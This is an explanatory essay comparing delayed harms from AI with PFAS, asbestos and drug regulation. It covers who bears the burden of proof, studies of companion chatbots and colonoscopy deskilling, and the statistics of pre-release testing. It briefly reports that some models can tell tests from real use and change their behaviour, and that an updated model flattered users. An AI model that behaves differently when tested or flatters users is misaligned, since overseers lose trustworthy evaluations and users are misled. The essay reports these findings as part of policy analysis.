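# Delayed harms from AI models and the burden of proof before release: what chemical and drug regulation can teach

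## Why compare AI models with chemicals and medicines?

A delayed harm is one that becomes visible only some time after exposure to its cause begins. Asbestos, some medicines and PFAS (a family of industrial chemicals) all caused delayed harms, and legislators wrote parts of today's chemical and drug law in response to such cases. Since 2019, several researchers and writers have suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause delayed harms too. AI is already used in schools, offices and hospitals, and if it causes harm, some of that harm could take years to appear or be impossible to undo. Chemical and drug regulators have spent decades on the questions this would raise, namely who must show what before a product goes on sale and who monitors it afterwards.

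### What happened with PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals whose carbon and fluorine atoms form one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. Because of that bond, they resist heat, repel oil and water, and hardly break down in soil, water or the human body. DuPont introduced the Teflon brand in 1949 and 3M introduced Scotchgard in 1956, according to the chronology in Grandjean's *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026). From 1951, DuPont used one of these chemicals, PFOA (also called C8), in connection with Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia.

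In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that Teflon dispersing agents enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses, and advised staff to handle the agents "with extreme care". Her report is the earliest of 39 industry documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained in litigation and that Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) analysed in *The Devil they Knew*. In 1970 a colleague at the plant noted that the company's own laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled". In a 90-day study that 3M ran in 1978, every monkey on the highest dose died. A year later DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a PFOA salt, and both died two days afterwards.

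Two of the eight pregnancies that DuPont reviewed among its workers around 1980 ended in the birth of a child with eye defects. Eight pregnancies are far too few to establish a cause, but a rat study in 1981 had also found eye changes in fetuses. DuPont moved women out of the areas with exposure and told employees it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects. The next year, after a second and less worrying rat study, it let the women return.

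DuPont also had blood data from 1981 showing that PFOA passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus. Under US law a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at once about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. In 1997 EPA staff asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" on PFOA, and DuPont left the 1981 data out of its reply. According to the EPA's memorandum on its settlement with DuPont, the agency first saw the data in March 2001, when Bilott sent copies. DuPont settled in December 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability, the Los Angeles Times reported in *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. By then researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested.

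A little evidence was public before then. The chemist Donald Taves reported unexplained organic fluorine in human blood in *Nature* in 1968, 3M's medical director published findings of raised levels in plant workers in 1980, and animal studies showing liver damage and tumours appeared during the 1980s. Few people followed up on these findings. Gaber and her colleagues date public recognition that PFAS are toxic to the late 1990s, and recognition that PFOA harms people to 2011. That year, a science panel that DuPont had to fund under a court settlement was reporting links to kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

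The accepted human evidence therefore came fifty years after the finding of enlarged livers in rats, and concealment explains only part of that delay. Enlarged livers in rats do not establish disease in people. Grandjean points out that chemists could not reliably measure organic fluorine at environmental levels until the late 1970s. Some of the diseases also take years to develop. But DuPont could have handed over the 1981 blood data without any further research, and it kept them in its files for twenty years. Anyone who takes PFAS as a model for AI has to say which of these delays they expect to recur, because better testing would shorten some and a duty to disclose would shorten others.

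Exposure continued after production stopped. US manufacturers phased out PFOS, a closely related chemical, in 2002 and PFOA by the end of 2015, yet Gaber and colleagues report that more than 90% of pregnant women in the United States are still exposed to both. The body takes about three years to clear half of its PFOA, so a person with no further exposure would still have about an eighth of the original amount after nine years.

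### Terms for slow harm

Hazard is the capacity to harm. Exposure is how much, how often and for how long people come into contact with the product. Risk combines hazard, exposure and the likelihood of harm. PFOA is equally hazardous in a sealed drum and in a town's tap water, but the drum poses a much smaller risk. Latency is the time between first exposure and visible harm. A latent harm is a harm or defect that is already present but unnoticed, whereas a delayed harm may not exist on the first day. An irreversible harm is one that stopping the exposure or withdrawing the product does not undo.

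The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the science, provides useful terms for discussing AI. An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers combine one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful content, to make an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Deployment means making a system available for use, either inside the company or to customers. Release means giving other people access to the model itself. A developer can provide access through a connection to its own computers, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, copy and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. A frontier model is one of the most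 capable general-purpose models of its time. A model in an AI system is like a chemical in the coating of a frying pan, because people buy the pan and may never learn what is in it.

The burden of proof determines whether the developer or the regulator loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. It is easily confused with the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The DuPont case depended partly on the standard. Nobody disputed that manufacturers had a duty to report substantial risks, but DuPont maintained that its 1981 data merely confirmed earlier animal results and were "not conclusive". If a judge had required conclusive evidence, the duty would have covered far fewer findings. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, which the University of Cambridge summarised, the psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias propose a lower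 standard for digital technology when a company obstructs independent research or hides its own safety tests. Policymakers would then need less evidence of harm before they start testing remedies.

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the required tests and approved the sale. Post-market surveillance means systematically collecting evidence about a product's harms after release. Three regimes combine these in different ways.

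REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, requires companies that make or import a substance in large amounts to register it and supply data on its risks. Its principle is "no data, no market", and industry bears the burden of collecting the data and demonstrating safety.

Under the 1976 US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the government for decades had to demonstrate a significant risk before it could restrict a chemical already in use. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* recounts that PFAS were among some 65,000 chemicals that could stay on the market without testing because they predated the law.

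Pharmacovigilance is the post-market surveillance of medicines. Once a drug is in use, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects. Regulators search these reports for safety signals, which are patterns that suggest a new harm and need investigation.

### Who has compared AI with toxic substances

Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School compared machine learning to asbestos in 2019. He said that it turns up everywhere although its users never "explicitly install it", and that it may have "latent bad effects" that people regret once it is too hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, published the remark that June. According to its page *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019), he made it at a Harvard Medical School conference on precision medicine. A year later, in *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020), Zittrain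 added that manufacturers build the technology into other products without any check on behalf of the public, and that the injury could come "both now and down the line". He is as concerned with knowing where the technology is as with the harm it does, because an owner cannot remove asbestos without knowing which walls contain it.

Plastics raise a similar worry about removal. In *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*, an essay for the law and policy site Just Security, Baxter (2026) recalls that researchers found plastic particles in the stomachs of seabirds in the 1960s, when nobody foresaw particles in the human brain. According to Baxter, almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI, so consumers can hardly steer the market by refusing it. Baxter concludes that legislators should set rules by level of risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act, before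 AI becomes as hard to remove as plastic. Shah (2025) drew the same parallel a few months earlier in *Is AI the new plastic?*, but was more pessimistic about how much time remains.

Miranda Bogen, who writes on AI policy, is more interested in who holds the evidence. Her essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) begins with DuPont's rats and moves on to the US agencies that had to judge low-dose chemicals and radiation in the 1970s and 1980s. She concludes from these cases that evidence companies collect about their own products may stay private for years, and that small exposures can add up to serious harm without any single event that a victim could point to. She also concludes that officials should separate the scientific estimate of a risk (for which US agencies adopted a four-step method) from the political decision to accept it, since otherwise either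 can be passed off as the other. Bilott himself has connected PFAS with AI in *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology.

Others have looked to chemical law for procedures. In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Leigh Dodds (2020) described what he called a thought experiment based on REACH. Companies would register their AI systems with a standard set of documents, test them under agreed protocols, and share data and costs, as chemical firms share test results to reduce animal testing. Dodds had well-defined uses in mind, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. He conceded that data sharing works best where systems need similar data, that personal data would need protection, and that society might prefer to ban some uses outright. The scheme suits general-purpose models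 less well because their developers cannot list every use in advance.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) also used the rules on new chemicals and pesticides as precedents for governing a product before it reaches the market. They picked these industries because accidents there can be severe, widespread, hard to repair and comparatively fast. The same body of law has served as a model for both sudden and slow AI disasters, but a rule that suits one kind may do little for the other.

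None of these comparisons is evidence that AI causes delayed harm. Bogen writes that some harms "will surely accumulate at a low dose", but she cites no evidence comparable to the 1961 rat study, so this remains a reasonable suspicion. The choice of examples also biases the argument, since asbestos and PFAS are famous because they turned out badly. Bogen's own history shows that caution can misfire too, particularly when a rule is based on hazard without accounting for exposure. Under a 1958 US law, regulators could not approve a food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose. When they banned artificial sweeteners based on rat studies, critics objected that the doses bore no relation to what people consume.

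### Where the comparison is weaker

Bogen herself concedes some differences. She writes that the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while the number of AI models keeps growing and a minor change can alter how safe a model is.

AI models and chemicals differ less in number than they appear to. Legal Planet cites an estimate of 350,000 chemicals and mixtures on the world market, only a handful of them properly tested. Small changes matter in chemistry too. By Grandjean's figures, the body takes under two and a half years to clear half of one PFAS and about nine years to clear half of another. The difference in stability is more serious. PFOA is the same molecule today as in 1951, so a 1981 study of it still applies. Developers revise AI products while people are using them, sometimes weekly, and Matias warns that research on such a product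 can be out of date before it is complete. A harm that took ten years to appear would be discovered long after the model that caused it was no longer in use.

The other difference that Bogen concedes is free expression. Generative models produce text and images and help people find and combine information, so limiting their deployment also limits what people can read, write and publish with them. Banning a solvent doesn't limit expression in this way, so chemical law gives legislators no guidance on the problem.

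### Three kinds of slow harm

The writers who warn of slow harm from AI have at least three different things in mind.

Some harms may build up in the people who use AI. Baxter gives the example of a graduate who can no longer write an essay without help. This kind of harm most resembles PFOA in the blood, because it may be absent on the first day and grow with use. In principle, researchers can look for it by following heavy and light users over time.

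Defects in a model that surface late are different, because the delay is in discovering them. The flaw is there on the day of release, like asbestos in a wall, but is found only when someone makes an unusual request or connects the model to a new tool. Testing may not shorten this delay much. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies also build products on one another's models, so a single flaw can be present in many places. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

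Other harms are changes in society that no single user notices. Bogen contrasts a hiring program that openly rejects an applicant with one that consistently ranks certain applicants a little lower. Someone can see and dispute the rejection. The lower ranking may do just as much damage over thousands of decisions while each applicant sees nothing unusual, and the people it affects may never have used AI themselves. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, from AI hazards, which are potential dangers. A slow shift in who gets hired might never produce an incident to report. It would show only in statistics for whole populations, and if nearly every employer used similar software, researchers would have few unaffected applicants for comparison. PFAS pose the same difficulty, since an estimated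 97% of people in the United States have them in their blood.

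## What evidence is there that deployed AI models cause delayed harm?

Researchers have looked for delayed harm from AI mainly among people who use chatbots for company and doctors who work with AI tools. Some studies point to harm and others find none. The surveys that follow people for a year cannot establish cause, and most experiments that could lasted only a few weeks. Few studies have measured defects that surface late or slow changes in society, although there are many arguments about both.

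### Chatbots as companions

Character.AI is a service where people chat with invented characters, who may play a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its American users and invited them to a second survey about a year later, which 439 answered. The surveys covered how large a part chatting played in users' daily lives (its intensity), whether they used the characters for companionship, and how much they confided in them. The researchers measured well-being by averaging six answers, each on a seven-point scale, about topics such as loneliness, belonging and satisfaction with life.

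Heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. The estimates of this direct link were all −0.03 or −0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The researchers did find an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying two links. People who reported chatting intensively in the first survey tended to do so again in the second, and those who did so in the second tended to have lower well-being. The indirect effect was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 each for companionship and confiding.

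These effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people typically differ from one another. Someone one standard deviation above the average in intensity at the start would, by this route, score about three hundredths of a standard deviation lower in well-being a year later. That change is too small to notice in a friend. The p-values, between 0.025 and 0.048, are also only just below the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

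A bigger problem is that the second link is between use and well-being measured in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. People who feel worse may chat more. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by estimating how much people had used the service between the two surveys. Use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. That could mean that recent use matters most, but it is also what we would expect if people turn to chatbots when they already feel low.

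The researchers suggest that chatbots take the place of human company. People who chatted more intensively at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person (a link of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). The product of these two links is again about −0.02. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen.

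The study also lost nearly 63% of its original participants, most of them because they had left Prolific, the platform through which the researchers recruited them. Intensive users were less likely to return than light users, and people with high well-being were less likely to return than people with low well-being. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but this cannot fully recover the missing answers. If harm grows with use, the study lost many of the people in whom it would be easiest to see. The uneven losses also make the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but happier participants were more likely to have left in between.

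Half of the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when they joined the study, so it would have missed any early harm. It also had no comparison group of people who had never used the service.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed a broader group of 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, for example to have regular conversations or get advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 people completed all four surveys.

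The result depends on how one measures loneliness. When Folk and Dunn used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolated people used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection.

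Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go while a person's general sense of connection is stable, so a mild influence would show up in those feelings first. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find once the results are in, and Folk and Dunn themselves call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. Their design has one advantage over the Character.AI study, because it measures use first and isolation afterwards. It still cannot exclude a third factor, such as a spell of depression, that causes both.

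Experiments can rule out self-selection because they assign people at random to use a chatbot or not. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they rated the effect on their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

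With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial of this kind can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, far larger than anything in the Character.AI study. Its results therefore make a large, fast harm unlikely but give little evidence about a small or slow one. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported bigger effects on their relationships, which they suggest may be cause for concern. But the same people tended to rate those effects as more helpful, which weakens the case for alarm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a larger, four-week trial with 981 people, which also found no significant effect of the kinds of chatbot use they assigned.

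Other experiments found benefits. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 very lonely Chinese college students to either a programme of conversations with Replika or the usual psychological support. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, points out that the students probably knew which group was the experimental one, and their expectations may have affected their answers. The programme also included tasks, such as regularly describing their feelings, which might have helped without a chatbot. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, short-term studies by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions relieve loneliness about as well as contact with a person does.

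A third result is less favorable to chatbots, though it does not show harm. Dunn and her colleagues assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student chosen at random, or write in a journal. The Association for Psychological Science reports that loneliness fell most in those who talked to another student, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Talking to a chatbot may comfort someone in the short term but, over a year, take the place of friendships that would have helped more. Effects may also differ between people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that an earlier survey from the laboratory behind the Character.AI study linked lower well-being to seeking emotional support from AI companions among people with few social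 ties. For now, delayed harm from companion chatbots is a reasonable hypothesis with weak support. Confirming it would take a randomised trial lasting a year or more, and its organisers would have to persuade people to use or avoid a chatbot throughout.

### Loss of skill

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for loss of skill because doctors' performance already has a standard measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

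Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool in late 2021, as part of a trial that used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

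Other things also changed in those months. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, commenting as an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the rate may have fallen because doctors were tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result.

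During the same three months, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. Chance could explain that difference. But earlier trials found that such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points, so the absence of a clear rise suggests that something lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials also did worse when working without it, and the Polish data fit either explanation.

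Whatever the cause, the growths that doctors missed may not have been the most dangerous ones, because the average number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063).

A Norwegian trial from June 2026 provides a check on the Polish study, though Yuichi Mori worked on both. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the levels in the two countries are not directly comparable, but the changes are informative. The last column of the table covers days without AI during the same months for Poland, and the period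 after AI was taken away for Norway.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had access to it. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, and the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

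Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the contrast with Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. If so, the effect resembles a lapse of attention that fades once doctors stop using the tool, and it would not be an irreversible harm. A clinic that uses AI permanently would still have to worry about days when the tool fails.

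The Norwegian result is also uncertain. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible effects runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. This range includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%.

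In a reassuring study over three years, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on the study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors change over three years for many reasons, an objection that also applies to their own trial.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning published in October 2026, classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis but does not confirm it. The nine studies on which the review mainly rests do not include the Norwegian trial, which would have made the case for lasting harm look weaker. The review also describes doctors who followed wrong advice from an AI model despite training in how such models work. That danger is immediate, so a short experiment can reveal it,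 whereas loss of skill shows only when someone takes the tool away.

These results may not hold for other kinds of work. Spotting polyps is a narrow visual task, and the software that assists with it is much simpler than a general-purpose model. The doctors had also learned the skill before they used the software, whereas Baxter's graduate who cannot write an essay without help may never have learned how. The inexperienced Norwegians come closest to that case, but even they had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A direct test would be to teach some beginners a task with AI and others the same task without it, then assess all of them without AI some months later.

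### Defects that surface late

In experiments, training data has passed safety screening and still given a model a fault that appeared only later. These experiments do not show how often deployed models have such faults, or how much harm the faults do.

Some defects surface quickly. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users too much. To estimate how long defects usually stay hidden, researchers would need a register of when each model came out and when someone first noticed each defect. Even then, the estimate would be too low, because the register would omit defects that nobody had found yet.

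### Changes in society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument about slow harm. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak, since they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate.

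Suppose AI takes over more and more of that work. Companies and governments that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't, so competition pushes the others to follow. As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. Losses in one area then spread to others. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can still spend money on lobbying, and the resulting laws may weaken workers elsewhere. All this can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it. By the time people want to reverse it, they may no longer be able to.

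People would keep their bargaining power if AI made their work more valuable instead of replacing them. Even if they lost that economic leverage, they might keep their political rights. Citizens could in principle tax the wealth that AI produces, or own a share of it, and go on governing through elections. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such arrangements would last once governments no longer depended on their citizens, but no society has yet been in that position.

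Statistics could test parts of this argument. If it is right, workers in countries and industries that adopt AI quickly should receive a smaller share of income, and governments should afterwards respond less to what most people want. The second change would be stronger evidence, because ordinary automation could also cause the first. It would count against the argument if AI did much of the work in a country and voters still changed taxes and laws as readily as before. If the argument is right, people should lose little influence while institutions still need them, so the absence of any such loss today is only weak evidence against it. Its supporters could make it easier to test by stating in advance how much change a given level of AI adoption should produce.

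Harm to social life is similarly hard to attribute to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when someone gives time to a chatbot, friends and relatives lose company too, so the harm could spread to people who never use one. They did not survey those friends and relatives. Conversation was also declining before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer of recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which the number of words spoken per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of 28%. A further fall in the 2020s would therefore be weak evidence by itself that chatbots reduce conversation. Researchers would have to show that the decline had steepened, and most sharply among chatbot users and the people close to them.

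Bogen's example of biased ranking is easier to test. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* she argues that measuring the effects of such narrow systems is tractable, though she gives no measurements for her example, a hiring program that ranks certain applicants slightly lower every time. A small bias could add up. Suppose that equally good applicants from two groups receive offers from 2% and 1.6% of their applications. After 50 applications each, 64% of the first group would have at least one offer, compared with 55% of the second. This assumes that the outcome of each application is independent of the others. If many employers use the same software, the same people may rank low everywhere, and the harm would fall more heavily on them.

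A researcher who could see only the offers would need about 17,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level. Someone with access to the software could use far fewer, by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as a name, and comparing their ranks. If the ranks matched, there would be no such bias to add up. If they differed, the researcher would still have to check whether human recruiters do any better, and follow real applicants for several years to see whether the low rankings cost them jobs and pay. The companies that sell or use the software can collect the rankings routinely.

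## Can testing before release detect a harm that takes years to appear?

Testing before release can reveal a harm only if the harm, or a reliable early sign of it, appears during the test. Testing more people can make up for a harm's rarity, but it only partly makes up for delay, and it doesn't help at all if every case appears after the test ends.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company tests a product on n people and none of them is harmed. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If each person independently has the same probability p of harm, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate not rejected satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/n.

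If a test on n people finds no cases of a harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a clean test on 3,000 people, the company can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 but not a rate of 1 in 2,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, it needs to test about 30,000 people.

A trial that finds no cases of a harm can still fail to rule out a large increase in risk. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 person-years. If no patient's liver fails, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure is 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 each year, the drug could multiply that rate almost a hundredfold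 and the trial could still find no cases.

Counting in person-years also assumes that the risk is the same in the first month as in the ninth year, which isn't true of a delayed harm. Three hundred patients followed for ten years make 3,000 person-years too, but the two studies aren't interchangeable for detecting a harm that takes years to appear.

### Adding a delay

Suppose a product eventually harms 1 user in 10,000, after delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three years. Cases start to appear on the first day and then become less frequent. The share visible after t years is 1 − e^(−t/3), so about 8% of cases are visible after 90 days and half after about two years. A few take more than ten years to appear.

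During a 90-day test, about 1 user in 127,000 would show the harm. By the rule of three, the company would need to test three times that many users, or about 380,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| Length of test | Share of cases visible by the end | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, if the harm is immediate | 100% | 30,000 |
| 90 days | 8% | 380,000 |
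| 1 year | 28% | 106,000 |
| 3 years | 63% | 47,000 |

If a company tested 30,000 people for 90 days, it would have a 79% chance of seeing no cases. That result would be compatible with an eventual rate of about 1 in 800, but a company that overlooked the delay might conclude that the product harms fewer than 1 user in 10,000.

The exponential distribution is an optimistic assumption because it implies that some cases appear right away. If the harm never appears before day 90, a 90-day test will find no cases, however large the sample.

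A large AI company could find 380,000 testers more easily than a drug company could. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the test would need fewer than one in a thousand of them. But a test of that size is itself a small release. About 38 participants would eventually be harmed, and only about three of those 38 would show it by day 90.

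### Harms that people suffer anyway

In the example so far, anyone who sees one case knows what caused it. That is sometimes realistic. The limb defects that thalidomide caused were otherwise very rare, so a few cases were enough to make doctors suspicious. But loneliness, depression and poor exam results are common with or without AI. Nobody can tell from one lonely user whether a chatbot caused the loneliness, so researchers have to compare a group that uses the product with a group that does not.

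Suppose that 5% of people would have a spell of depression during the test anyway, and that the product raises this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, researchers would need between 31,000 and 32,000 people in each group, depending on the formula. With 32,000 in each group, they should expect about 1,600 cases among people without the product and 1,760 among people using it. The gap between two such groups varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 56 cases. The expected gap of 160 cases is just over the 2.8 standard deviations needed for an 80% chance of detection.

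This product harms 1 user in 200, fifty times the rate in the earlier example, yet the researchers need about twice as many people in total.

Delay greatly increases the sample a trial needs. If only 8% of the extra cases appear within 90 days, the gap shrinks from half a percentage point to about 0.04 points. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so each group would need nearly five million people. The chatbot trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues had fewer than a thousand participants in total.

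### What happened to drugs after approval

Drug companies usually test on far fewer people than these examples require. According to The Hospitalist, Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues said that most pivotal trials, the ones on which approval rests, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even if nobody in a trial of 1,000 has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 3 in 1,000, and that bound applies only to the first six months.

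In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), Ross's team also followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. At least one of these events affected 71 of the drugs (32%). The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

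Those 4.2 years include the time it takes doctors to notice and report a problem and the FDA to investigate it, so they don't measure how long a harm takes to appear. A side effect that appears within an hour but affects very few patients could take just as long to reach the label. The events were also mostly warnings, and only 3 of the 123 were withdrawals, so in nearly every case the FDA judged that patients and doctors could manage the newly discovered risk. The study shows that the FDA often learns something important about a drug's safety years after approving it, even though companies must run trials first, but it doesn't show that a third of new drugs should have stayed off the market.

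Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on early evidence that it probably works. Downing and colleagues found that these drugs had later safety events at about 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, after adjusting for other characteristics. The difference may be due to less testing or to the kinds of drug and patient involved.

A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, reports a higher rate. Of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label. Downing and colleagues did not count such additions, and at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would meet their narrower definition.

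### Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

Companies can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes early and predicts the outcome that matters. Lower blood pressure can stand in for fewer strokes, and a shrinking tumour for longer survival. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* points out that the FDA's faster pathways often rely on fewer and shorter trials that may not measure how patients fare in the end.

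A surrogate is misleading when a treatment changes it without changing the outcome, or affects the outcome in some other way. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, with main results published in 1989 and 1991. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, did suppress them, and would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats. But 63 of the 755 patients who took these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

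Before trusting a surrogate, researchers have to measure both the early sign and the late outcome, preferably in several trials of different treatments. This takes at least as long as the harm takes to appear. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* covers drugs that the FDA approved on the basis of surrogates, but only those approved through 2012, because companies had not had time to complete and publish postapproval trials of newer drugs.

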